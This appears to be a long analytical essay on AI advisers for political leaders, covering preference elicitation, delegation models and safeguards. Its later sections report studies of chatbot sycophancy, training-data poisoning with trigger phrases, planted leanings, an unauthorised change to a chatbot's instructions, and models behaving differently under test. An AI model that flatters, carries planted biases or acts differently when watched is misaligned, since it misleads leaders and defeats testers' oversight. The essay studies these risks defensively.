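Ellis and Huang's participants saw all the prizes and probabilities, and their new choices closely resembled their old ones. A leader makes few decisions about war, and those decisions vary much more. The leader could answer hypothetical questions instead, but might too readily claim to be willing to lose an election when none is at stake. Ellis and Huang's participants had money at stake, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. So 74% is probably optimistic for a leader's choices in a crisis, although an adviser could also learn from years of speeches and meetings.

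Past decisions are also hard to interpret because they depend on beliefs as well as aims. Kennedy may have preferred the blockade to the air strike General Taylor favored because he cared more about avoiding war, or because he thought a strike was more likely to cause one. In a lottery experiment, the researcher knows the chances and can work out a person's aims from their choice. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers were arguing largely about what the chances were. An AI adviser with access to the forecasts a leader received at the time could separate the leader's aims from their beliefs somewhat better.

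Constraints cause a similar problem. If a president signs a weak treaty because the Senate would reject a strong one, an AI that sees only the decision can't tell whether the president wanted a weak treaty. Leaders also make mistakes, and a system that learns only from their decisions will learn those too. The adviser could ask which decisions the leader would make again, and what they would have done with a friendlier legislature. The answers might be self-serving, but they would help distinguish aims from compromises and mistakes.

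Sometimes a leader's record and instructions will conflict, and models differ in which they follow. Ellis and Huang gave models both a person's prompt and their earlier choices, and looked at the cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A president with a confrontational record who asked for a cautious plan might therefore get a more cautious one from Claude than from GPT-5.4. The safest course is for the adviser to point out the conflict and ask about it, since the president may have changed his or her mind.

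To act well for someone, an AI needs information about their circumstances as well as their preferences. In Project Deal, one agent understood an employee's taste very well but bought him exactly the same snowboard he already had, because nobody had told it what he owned.

### Aims that leaders keep vague

Leaders often have good reasons not to say what they want. For decades, the United States has mostly avoided saying whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. The policy is meant to discourage China from attacking without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence. Vagueness can also hold a coalition together.

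A president could be vague in public and precise with an AI adviser, so this kind of vagueness doesn't prevent elicitation in principle. But precise answers are dangerous if they leak. After a few questions, the prime minister's adviser has a record that she would settle for getting none of the province back if that kept her alliance together. If the enemy obtained this record, they would offer her nothing and concentrate on frightening her allies. Her original statement that she wanted the whole province back was a much better opening position, even though it described her aims poorly.

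A leader may also be vague because of indecision. A president doesn't need to know today whether to fight for Taiwan, and the right answer may depend on how a war starts. If the AI presses for an answer, the president will probably give one, but the staff might then treat the president's guess about a hypothetical war as policy.

Conditional advice avoids some of these problems. The adviser could give the prime minister one plan for a leader who cares most about territory and another for a leader who cares most about allies, and she could choose between them without explaining why. This works well when only one or two trade-offs matter. Ten yes-or-no trade-offs would produce 1,024 combinations, though many of them would lead to the same plan.

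### Questions that change the answer

Questions can also affect the aims people report. In another experiment in their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues gave some students four sample objectives for choosing a business school, three of them about reputation or rankings. These students later found that they had missed 10.8 objectives that mattered to them, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. The samples seem to have kept students thinking about similar objectives. An AI adviser that began by asking a president, "Do you want to punish the aggressor, for example?" could narrow the president's thinking in the same way. It should let the president list objectives first and offer suggestions afterwards.

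The students who saw examples did not tick significantly more or fewer objectives on the master list, so the examples changed what came to mind, but there is no sign that they changed what the students cared about. Paired choices may shape what a leader cares about. If Lindblom was right that people form their aims while choosing, the prime minister may have had no ranking of territory and allies until the adviser asked her for one.

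That would give whoever writes the questions a lot of influence. The prime minister might have answered differently if the adviser had mentioned that the two departing allies had sent no troops. An aide who disagrees with the adviser's conclusion could write some of the pairs. The adviser should also tell her its conclusion plainly, such as "You would give up the province to keep the alliance", and ask whether she accepts it. If the sentence horrifies her, she has learned something about her aims, and the adviser should start again.

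### A model of the president

The most ambitious version of elicitation would be a model that predicts what a president wants on any subject. Rozenshtein (2025) imagines such a model, TrumpGPT, in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. Developers would train it on the president's speeches, policy statements, executive orders and social media posts, and keep it up to date. Agencies would use it to check memos, agendas and recommendations against the president's predicted preferences. Rozenshtein thinks even a very attentive president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential "opinion" on everything else, from wetlands permits to rural broadband.

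Rozenshtein warns against this system. He fears it would let one person control the whole executive branch, and he values the independence and expert dissent it would remove. But a similar model could be used more narrowly in strategic advice. DiNapoli's Presidential Model has no agent for finding out what the president wants, and a preference model could fill that gap by screening options before the president sees them.

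The training data would be a problem. Speeches and posts are public statements, where deliberate vagueness is most useful to a president. Executive orders are real decisions, but lawyers and officials help write them, and the orders reflect what the courts and Congress will tolerate. A model trained on this material might predict a president's next speech very well and still be wrong about what he or she would accept in a secret bargain like Kennedy's over the missiles in Turkey.

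In Rozenshtein's design, the president occasionally reviews a sample of the model's decisions as a check. This is a good idea, but the president should answer before seeing the model's answer, because it is easy to approve an opinion that looks reasonable. The sample would also have to be large. If the model were wrong about 5% of decisions and the president reviewed 20 at random, there would be a 36% chance of finding no mistakes.

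Random samples would also contain mostly routine matters, because governments make far more decisions about permits than about war. A model could pass every review with almost no evidence about when the president would use force. If an official asked whether the president would fight for an island he had never mentioned, the model would produce an answer even if the president had no view. The model should be able to report that it has too little evidence to answer, and the official should then ask the president.

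## When should a leader take advice, and when delegate?

A leader often has an adviser who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She can ignore the adviser, listen and then decide, or let the adviser decide. Economists have shown that delegating can serve her better than listening and then deciding, even though she gives up control. But their argument depends on the adviser having something to hide, which may not be true of an AI.

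### Why an expert stays vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. In a diplomatic version, a president chooses how hard to press a rival government, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as hard as possible). The best level for her depends on how determined the rival is, which her adviser knows and she doesn't. To her, every level is equally likely to be the best. Her loss is the square of her error, so one large error does more harm than several small ones that add up to the same size. The adviser is a hawk who always wants slightly more pressure than she does, by an amount b that they both know.

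Suppose b is 0.1 and the right level for the president is 0.5. If she took the adviser at his word, he would say 0.6. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1, so he would say 0.7, and so on. She can't believe any exact figure, but she can believe a rough report. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the rule for where the adviser can credibly draw the line. With two possible reports, "low" and "high", it comes to:

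cut-off = 0.5 − 2b

At b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3. The president chooses 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, when she hears "low", and 0.65 when she hears "high". If the right level is exactly 0.3, the hawk wants 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, so he doesn't mind which report he gives. Below 0.3 he prefers "low" and above it he prefers "high", so he has no reason to lie.

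Her average loss follows from the widths of the two ranges:

loss with advice = (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.031

Without advice, she would choose 0.5 every time and lose 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.083. If she delegates, the hawk applies exactly 0.1 too much pressure every time, so she loses only 0.1², or 0.010, which is less than she would lose by relying on the hawk's vague advice.

*The president's average loss (lower is better)*

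| Difference in aims (b) | Deciding alone | Taking advice | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and the adviser's advice carries no information. Delegating still beats deciding alone until b is about 0.29. At 0.3, the president should ignore him and decide alone. These figures assume that she and the adviser reach the most informative understanding available to them. They could also get stuck in one where his advice is uninformative and she ignores it.

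Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent unless their aims differ a lot relative to the principal's uncertainty. If the right level of pressure could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the president's expected loss from deciding alone would be 0.333, and it would be worth delegating even to the hawk with b = 0.3.

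### Limits, vetoes and yes-or-no decisions

Few leaders would let an adviser choose without any limit, but they can delegate within one. Suppose the president lets the hawk with b = 0.3 choose any level up to 0.7. When the right level is below 0.4, he overshoots by 0.3 as before. When it is higher, he chooses 0.7, which is often fairly close. Her average loss falls to 0.054, which is lower than if she decided alone or delegated without a limit. Kennedy set such a limit in October 1962 when he restricted the strike plans to missiles and missile sites.

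A limit set in advance differs from a veto, which lets the leader reject a proposal after seeing it. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, presents a model in which this result does not hold. Economic theory therefore gives a president no firm reason to give up her veto, and she would be reckless to give up a veto over starting a war because of one model.

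Many decisions about war are closer to a yes-or-no choice than to a point on a scale, and for these, taking advice and delegating can produce the same result. Suppose the president wants to strike if a threat exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her hawkish adviser wants to strike if it exceeds 0.4. He recommends a strike whenever the threat is above 0.4. She knows that the threat averages 0.7 when he does, so she orders the strike. In one out of six of these strikes, the threat is below 0.5, and she would have refused if she had known. Although she makes every decision herself, the outcome is the same as if she had delegated to him.

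A biased adviser can still be useful for comparing options. In Wolitzky's example, a seller with two goods wants the buyer to take either one and doesn't care which, so the seller can honestly say which is better. Under the example's assumptions, this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds and also leaves the buyer better off. Similarly, a general who wants a strike may be a poor judge of whether to attack, but if he has no favourite among the plans, the president can trust him to say which is best.

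### A misstated objective is not a hidden agenda

An AI adviser with a badly stated objective can behave like the hawk. If the president asks for slightly more pressure than she really wants, a system that follows her instruction will apply too much. If she delegates to it, or accepts its recommendations without thinking, she loses b², as she would with the hawk.

But the hawk is vague because an exact report would reduce his influence. An AI system whose only goal is to follow its instructions has no reason to be vague. It can report exactly how determined the rival is and, separately, recommend a level of pressure based on the objective the president gave it. If she can work out the right level from the report, her loss is zero, compared with 0.010 if she delegates. Taking advice from an honest AI is then better than delegating to it, however badly she stated her objective. The economists'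 case for delegation depends on the adviser concealing information, and a misstated objective alone does not cause an AI to do that.

The case for taking advice rather than delegating depends on the leader being able to use the AI's report. She may well recognise the right response to a particular situation even if she couldn't have stated a general objective beforehand. But if she has ten minutes to read a forty-page report, she may simply adopt its recommendation. The system may also slant its reports if training has given it an aim of its own, such as winning her approval.

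The comparison with b also fails in other ways. The president can allow for her adviser's hawkishness because she knows about it, but she can't allow for mistakes in her own instructions to the AI, because she would have corrected any she knew about. She can, however, reduce such mistakes by answering the AI's questions, whereas answering the adviser's questions would not make the adviser less hawkish.

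In the model, b is also the same in every situation, but the effect of a forgotten aim varies. If the president forgot to mention her allies, the omission may make no difference to a dozen decisions about trade but ruin one about where to station troops. A system's good record on small matters is therefore weak evidence that she can safely delegate a large one.

### Who really decides?

A leader can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They point out that a country's president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

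In their model, the principal finds out which option she likes best with probability E, and the agent finds out which he likes best with probability e. If she knows her best option, she chooses it and gains B. If only he is informed, she approves his favourite, because choosing blindly would be worse. On average his favourite gives her a fraction α of B, where α measures how well their aims match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she gets:

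value = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

For example, suppose B = 10, α = 0.7, and a president has time to study one decision in five (E = 0.2). With staff who find a good option half the time (e = 0.5), her expected payoff is 4.8, and the staff effectively make 40% of the decisions. With an AI adviser that finds one 90% of the time, her payoff rises to about 7.0 and her formal authority is unchanged, but the AI effectively makes 72% of the decisions.

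The better adviser also gives her less reason to study the question herself. Knowing her own best option is worth 6.5 more to her than relying on the staff, but only 3.7 more than relying on the AI adviser. A sensible president would therefore check less as her adviser improved. This wouldn't be automation bias, because she would be right to check less, but an outside observer might find it hard to tell the difference. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority, and a head of government in a crisis is overloaded and short of time.

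In the example with the AI adviser, handing over formal authority would lower the president's value from 7.0 to 6.5, because she could no longer overrule the AI when she knew better. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for handing over authority is that people work harder to find good options when they know the boss can't overrule them. Authority also makes a job more attractive. Neither reason applies to an AI system, which will do the same work whether or not the president ignores the result. Even where the law would allow it, the case for formally delegating to an AI has to rest mainly on speed or on saving the president's attention.

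Human subordinates still matter because they supply the AI with information. Aghion and Tirole show that if a subordinate's aims differ enough from the boss's, the subordinate may withhold information that would help the boss investigate. A defence ministry that expects the prime minister's AI adviser to find flaws in its plans might be slow to share its files.

Gans (2025) argues in *AI as Strategist* that an AI strategist needs formal control least where people find the AI most credible, because they will follow its advice anyway. The economics paper, which shares its title with Mazarr's essay, is a thought experiment about companies. It assumes that AI will be strong where data are plentiful and less credible where decisions call for judgment. If the argument also applies to governments, a government could forbid its AI adviser to decide anything and still find that officials treated its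 recommendations as decisions.

### Presidents and their human advisers

It matters who a leader's advisers are, which suggests that leaders take more than facts from them. The best evidence that it matters is in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, for which Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They tested whether groups with more hawks made more aggressive decisions.

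Jost and colleagues used biographies to estimate how hawkish people were, because judging this from what they said in the meetings would have been circular. They fitted a statistical model to Cold War surveys that recorded the views of members of the American foreign-policy elite on the use of force, along with facts such as their party, education and military service. They then used the model's links between background and hawkish views to estimate the hawkishness of all 1,134 people who spoke in the meetings.

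The meetings involved real discussion. In a sample of 258, about a third of the presidents' contributions asked for information or advice, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement. Advisers also gave the kind of advice their backgrounds suggested. Those at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend force or confrontation than those at the 20th. The most hawkish adviser in an administration used about 73% fewer words about diplomacy than the most dovish.

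Groups with more hawkish advisers also made more conflictual decisions, even after accounting for the president's own hawkishness. Jost and colleagues checked several ways presidents might have picked advisers to suit a decision they already favoured. But they could not run an experiment, and a president privately leaning towards war may invite more generals in ways no record captures. The estimates of hawkishness are also rough, since two people with the same party and war record can disagree completely. The study is still good evidence that an adviser's leanings can affect what a government does, even when the leader makes the final decision. A leader's choice of AI model may affect decisions in a similar way.

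Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist, compared the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Many of the same experienced officials held office during both, but George H.W. Bush had run the CIA and been ambassador to the United Nations, while his son George W. Bush had almost no background in foreign policy. Saunders argues that the younger Bush's inexperience made him worse at checking his advisers' work, gave them more power, and left less room for dissent from people such as Colin Powell, the secretary of state.

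Her examples concern planning for Iraq after the invasion. George W. Bush asked his national security adviser, "A humanitarian army is going to follow our army into Iraq, right?" In March 2003, two weeks before the war, he asked the commander about the same subject and seemed satisfied when told there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities. Someone who had seen an occupation before might have asked who these mayors would be.

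Two wars are not much evidence, and the Gulf War and the Iraq War differed in more than who was president. George H. W. Bush stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait and never had to govern Iraq, while George W. Bush was deciding in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. Saunders's conclusion that an experienced team can't make up for an inexperienced leader is close to Machiavelli's rule that an unwise prince can't be well advised, and it may be too strong. But the skill she identifies, noticing what an answer leaves out, also matters when the adviser is an AI.

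She also explains why a briefing may not supply that skill. Economic models often assume that the leader lacks only one fact the expert has, such as how determined the rival is, and becomes an expert once told. There was no such fact in the planning for Iraq. This weakens the earlier conclusion that an honest AI adviser makes delegation pointless, because an inexperienced president may receive an accurate report and not know what to do with it. An AI adviser might help by suggesting the questions an experienced president would ask, but nobody has tested this with leaders.

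### What people do with AI advice

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared taking advice from an AI system with delegating to it. In the experiment, 243 people bargained in groups of three over coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, one with an AI adviser that suggested each move, one with an AI coach that commented on the player's own idea, and one with an AI delegate that made the move, which the player could not change. Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all three roles, and players could always choose to make their own move instead of using the AI.

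Afterwards, 44% of the players said they would prefer the adviser in future, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach, and the rest no AI. But only the games with the delegate produced noticeably larger gains.

| Help available | Group's gains, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| AI adviser | about the same |
| AI coach | about 3 points higher |
| AI delegate | about 8 points higher |

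The eight-point gain is only suggestive. It would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). Also, the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment.

Zhu and colleagues blame what they call a human filter. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed 29% of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of those who asked the coach about an offer then changed it. Players seem to have preferred modest, even-looking swaps to the bigger trades that would have made everybody better off.

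The details only partly fit this explanation. In the adviser games, players completed 158 trades that the AI had helped to propose, and these were nearly as valuable as the 160 in the delegate games. Most of the difference came from trades that players proposed without help, which were worth more when a delegate was available. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's bold offers may have improved everyone's bargaining, but they also suspect that skilled players were more likely to trade without the AI in those games. The time limit may also have mattered, because players had 60 seconds for each turn and waiting for the AI took more than ten of them, which left less time to consider the adviser's suggestions.

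For a head of government, the biggest limitation is that the experimenters told each player exactly what every chip was worth to him or her. Nobody had to work out an aim or explain it, so the experiment didn't test how delegation performs when the stated objective is wrong. Although shrinking a trade was a mistake by the experimenters' measure, a president who softens an AI's proposal may be correcting for something she forgot to mention. The larger gains also went to the group as a whole, and a government in a crisis doesn't usually want to maximise its rival's gains along with its own.

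*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision where people had to settle their own aims. Participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided beforehand how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the AI's advice as clearly more convincing than the human advice, and the AI as more rational and trustworthy. But on average they planned to give £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

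One reason may be that the AI adapted to the person. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it suggested an amount at all, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. In terms of the economists' model, the gap between adviser and principal shrank only because the adviser moved towards the principal's view. That could spare a leader some pressure from a machine with different values, but it could also deprive her of an opinion she needed to hear.

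The human advisers were ordinary participants who wrote about 65 words each, compared with 525 for the AI, so the ratings don't show that people would prefer an AI to an experienced diplomat. Choosing a donation is also mainly a matter of taste, whereas advice about whether a rival will back down contains facts the leader lacks and may change her decision more.

Neither experiment tested whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could revise their answers after a suggestion from a human or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI tended to be slightly wary of it. Automation bias was most common among those who knew a little, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and trust in AI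 also made a difference.

The participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than deciding whether to shoot it down. If the pattern holds for leaders, those who have used a chatbot for a few months and been impressed are most at risk. A short demonstration before a crisis could therefore do more harm than good. Staff would do better to show the leader cases where the system gave wrong answers in confident language.

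### When advisers know the leader has an AI

Most leaders who use an AI adviser will also keep human advisers, who may change their advice in response. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who can predict what a client's AI will recommend but doesn't know whether the client will ask it. The client averages whatever advice she gets with her own first opinion. The adviser chooses his recommendation to pull that average towards the result he wants.

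Suppose a general wants the president to send 10,000 troops and expects her AI to recommend 16,000. Her own first thought is also 10,000, and she averages it with the advice she gets, giving each opinion equal weight. The general recommends 10,000 if he is sure she won't ask the AI, but 4,000 if he is sure she will, because that brings the average of the three opinions to 10,000.

If the adviser thinks there is an even chance that the president has asked the AI, his best recommendation is about 8,200 troops. She then sends about 9,100 if she didn't ask the AI and 11,400 if she did, so he misses his target either way. In this example, his expected loss is greatest when the chance that she asks the AI is 60%, and zero when he is certain whether she does. A president who consults a chatbot privately, as Trump reportedly did with Grok, could therefore get distorted advice from staff who are only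 guessing that the president might do so.

Telling the general would remove the uncertainty but not the distortion, since he would then say 4,000. The troop number would be the one he wanted, which is good for the president only if he is right, and she would also lose his honest opinion. The adviser in this model could also be an AI system, so a company that sells one could tune its advice to offset a rival's.

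Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the client doesn't notice when an adviser shifts his advice to offset an AI's. A president who heard a general recommend 4,000 troops when he usually wanted more would probably ask why. Their experiment, in which 69 people made forecasts for an imaginary city, supports the idea that people average the advice they get. Participants gave weight to both AI recommendations they saw and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess. The experiment did not test whether real advisers shift their advice to offset an AI.

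The president could prevent some of the distortion by getting the general's recommendation in writing before anyone consults the AI, then letting him respond to the AI's advice. The general could still guess that advice by putting the question to the same commercial AI beforehand. Guessing would be harder if the president's system drew on files and stated objectives the general had never seen, and in the model an adviser can offset only the part of the AI's advice that he can predict.

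## How can an AI adviser mislead a leader, and what guards against it?

An AI adviser can mislead a leader even if no one around her is trying to. It can agree with her too readily, make her staff overconfident, or have a bias that someone built or planted in it. The damage can spread if other governments use the same system, and it is harder to catch if she has stopped consulting the people who would have objected.

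### Agreeing with the leader

Keren Yarhi-Milo, dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) argues that leaders judge rivals largely by personal impressions, while intelligence agencies pay more attention to weapons. If a president left a summit sure that a rival was bluffing and told a chatbot so, it might produce a well-organised memo supporting that impression.

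Language models tend to side with the user. Fortune (2026) describes a study in the journal *Science*, led by Myra Cheng of Stanford, that put nearly 12,000 social prompts to 11 leading models. Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, the models still took the person's side 51% of the time. Across all the prompts, the models affirmed what people had done 49% more often than humans did, according to TechTarget. People who got affirming replies in a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to settle it, yet they rated those replies more highly.

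However, a chatbot that agrees with people doesn't always push them further the way they were leaning. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made decisions and forecasts, such as how to invest, how much money to give a stranger, and what the stock market would do. They first reported which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the question with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But chatbot users who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. Even a chatbot told to be more sycophantic did not significantly widen it.

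This is good evidence against the simplest version of Yarhi-Milo's worry. The chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. But it also made them more confident on questions without one, and none of them had publicly promised to act, as Kennedy had over Cuba. Long conversations, such as the hours Trump reportedly spent questioning Grok, may also be worse. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University found that sycophancy tends to increase the longer people use a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

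Conlon and Schwardmann think people mostly know that chatbots agree too much and allow for it. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use an economic model to show that allowing for it is only a partial defence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a president wants to order a strike with an even chance of working. Her AI adviser can determine whether it will work. The AI always predicts success when the strike will work, but it also predicts success half the time when the strike will fail, because its training rewarded pleasing answers.

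Suppose an AI adviser is biased toward predicting success. In 100 cases, it predicts success 75 times and is right in 50 of them. A president who knows about the bias will put the chance of success at 67% when the AI predicts it, while one who doesn't know will put it at 100%. Even the president who knows has less information than an honest adviser would have given her. But the AI is always right when it predicts failure, so a leader should pay particular attention when a system that usually agrees with her doesn't.

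The most direct safeguard is to question the adviser without revealing what the leader believes or hopes is true. For example, staff can ask how a rival would react to a blockade without adding that the president expects the rival to back down. They still need to tell the adviser what the president wants to achieve.

Giving the AI an analysis to carry out may also help. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two AI agents analyse data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When human researchers did this, their beliefs about immigration affected their results. Giving the AI agents an anti-immigration belief moved their average estimate only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. However, data can rarely settle whether a rival is bluffing, and an AI system can often guess a president's opinion from her speeches.

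### Confidence that spreads through a staff

One of the experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's Taiwan exercise compared having an AI system at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that an analyst would hesitate to challenge a system that colleagues thought all-knowing, and that the group would settle on its answer. But they think staff could also use AI to attack a favoured plan or suggest options that nobody had considered.

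A recent trial suggests that experts easily follow an AI system's lead. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) analyse a policy with the help of an AI agent. The specialists had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. Without their knowledge, a coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for. They took the agent's side in 86% of the choices, and they were much more likely to abandon a side they had already taken if the agent argued against it.

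Afterwards, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The four leanings together predicted 82% of the specialists' final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Both options were defensible, so the specialists weren't making mistakes. The danger for a leader is false agreement. Suppose five analysts work separately with the same agent and each follows it 86% of the time. All five will follow it 47% of the time, and at least four will do so 85% of the time. Five analysts who chose at random would all agree only 6% of the time. The president would then have five matching reports, most of which probably wouldn't mention the agent.

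False agreement would be most dangerous in a nuclear crisis. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) argues that AI could make leaders overconfident that a first strike would destroy an enemy's weapons. He adds that a more capable system may make fewer routine errors but be more convincing when it does mislead. This is an argument rather than a finding, but the trial with the specialists makes it more plausible.

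A scored record is the best check on overconfidence. The adviser attaches a probability to each forecast, and staff later count how many came true. If an adviser makes 20 forecasts at 90% and only 15 come true, it is probably overconfident, because if each forecast really had a 90% chance, 15 or fewer would come true only about 4% of the time. Staff should score their own forecasts too, since the national security officials in Friedman's research were badly overconfident.

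Most of the record would come from routine questions, though, and would be little help in deciding whether to trust the system on a first strike. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a long record may belong to a system nobody uses any more. The score covers only the system's forecasts and doesn't measure how good its recommendations are.

### Leanings that somebody built or planted

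A coin toss set the agent's leaning in the specialists' trial, but a developer or ministry could set one deliberately or without noticing. Developers' training choices probably explain some of the differences in how readily models recommend force. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect a system to reflect the assumptions of the agency that builds it, and the agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems. If the Defense Department has the most capable adviser, the State Department could lose influence even if no one intended it.

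A model's leaning can also come from the sources it can read. In the last week of Japan's February 2026 election campaign, researchers asked five models from three companies which party various voters should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, according to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026). One of the researchers explains in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that news organisations increasingly block the software that collects web pages for AI companies, while some campaign websites stay open. The models then treated campaign material as neutral information.

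A foreign government could exploit this without hacking anything. It could publish hundreds of plausible articles about its own restraint and let AI systems read them, while newspapers that would contradict them remain closed to those systems. An adviser that searches only classified files and vetted sources would be safer, but its model would still have learned from the open web.

Attackers can also tamper with a model more directly. In October 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes reported that 250 planted documents in the training data could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Those models were small by current standards, and gibberish is much easier to notice than advice that is slanted only when a prompt mentions one country. Insiders can tamper more easily, by changing a model's instructions. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white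 genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and its developer, xAI, reported that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation.

CSIS wants governments to test and audit AI models routinely. Independent testers can find a general leaning fairly easily by giving several models the same crisis and changing only the countries' names. They are much less likely to find a planted leaning, because they would have to guess what triggers it. Models may also behave differently under test, as they did in Chupilkin's experiment, so testers should use prompts that look like the staff's real ones and repeat the tests after every update. The June 2026 directive's ban on unapproved changes should help a little, but it doesn't address a leaning that was there from the start.

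### The same model in several capitals

Governments often treat agreement between allies as confirmation. If British and German analysts separately conclude that a missile is nuclear, an American president has good reason to take the claim more seriously, but much less reason if both teams asked the same model.

Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each adviser's errors come from a shared source, such as a false article that all three have read, all three will be wrong for that same reason 10% of the time.

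*Three advisers, each wrong 20% of the time (invented numbers)*

| Where the errors come from | All three are wrong | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Half from a shared source | 10% | 14% |
| All from a shared source | 20% | 20% |

If the errors are independent, agreement reduces the chance of error from 20% to 1.5%. If half of them are shared, the chance falls only to 14%, so a leader who assumed independence would be far too confident.

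The usual advice is to ask models from several developers, as Bryson does in her academic work. This helps against a flaw in only one company's model, such as a change to its instructions. It helps less when the companies' models learned from the same text or search the same websites. In the Japanese experiment, models from three companies made the same recommendation. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) found that AI agents standing in for different people gave more uniform answers than the people did.

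Staff can measure how often several systems are wrong together by giving them a few hundred questions whose answers the staff already know. A slightly less accurate system may be the better second adviser if its errors differ from the first's. A government would want to run all the systems on its own computers to keep its questions secret.

Rivals could share errors too. Washington and Beijing would probably use different models, but both models might have been trained on the same mistaken books and articles about, for example, how North Korea's leaders would respond to a threat. Two smaller rivals might well buy the same American or Chinese model. Each could then describe the other's situation to its own copy and get a fair idea of the advice the other government was getting. This might prevent some surprises, but it would also show each side where the other's adviser could be fooled.

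### Losing the people who object

A leader with an AI adviser may consult fewer people, and autocrats could be the most tempted to do so. In a paper on dictators and their viziers, Egorov and Sonin argued that rulers who fear treason, especially weak ones, hire mediocre but loyal subordinates, because competent ones are better at judging potential plotters and therefore more dangerous. An AI adviser can't join a coup, so such a ruler could get competent advice without the usual risk, and would have less reason to keep the competent people he still had.

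In a model by Migrow, Park and Squintani, a leader has two advisers, one loyal but less informed and the other better informed but biased. She sometimes does best to stop consulting the loyal one, because this keeps the biased one truthful.

Human advisers also correct a leader's biases less than one might hope. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites three experiments in which neither discussion with peers nor consulting advisers significantly reduced hawkish biases, which are habits of thought that favour confrontation. In another experiment it cites, groups at first judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they got new information. The case for keeping human advisers therefore rests more on what they know and can do than on correcting the leader's biases. An official who thinks a war is a mistake can resign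 or testify to the legislature, whereas a president can shut out a chatbot's objections by closing its window.

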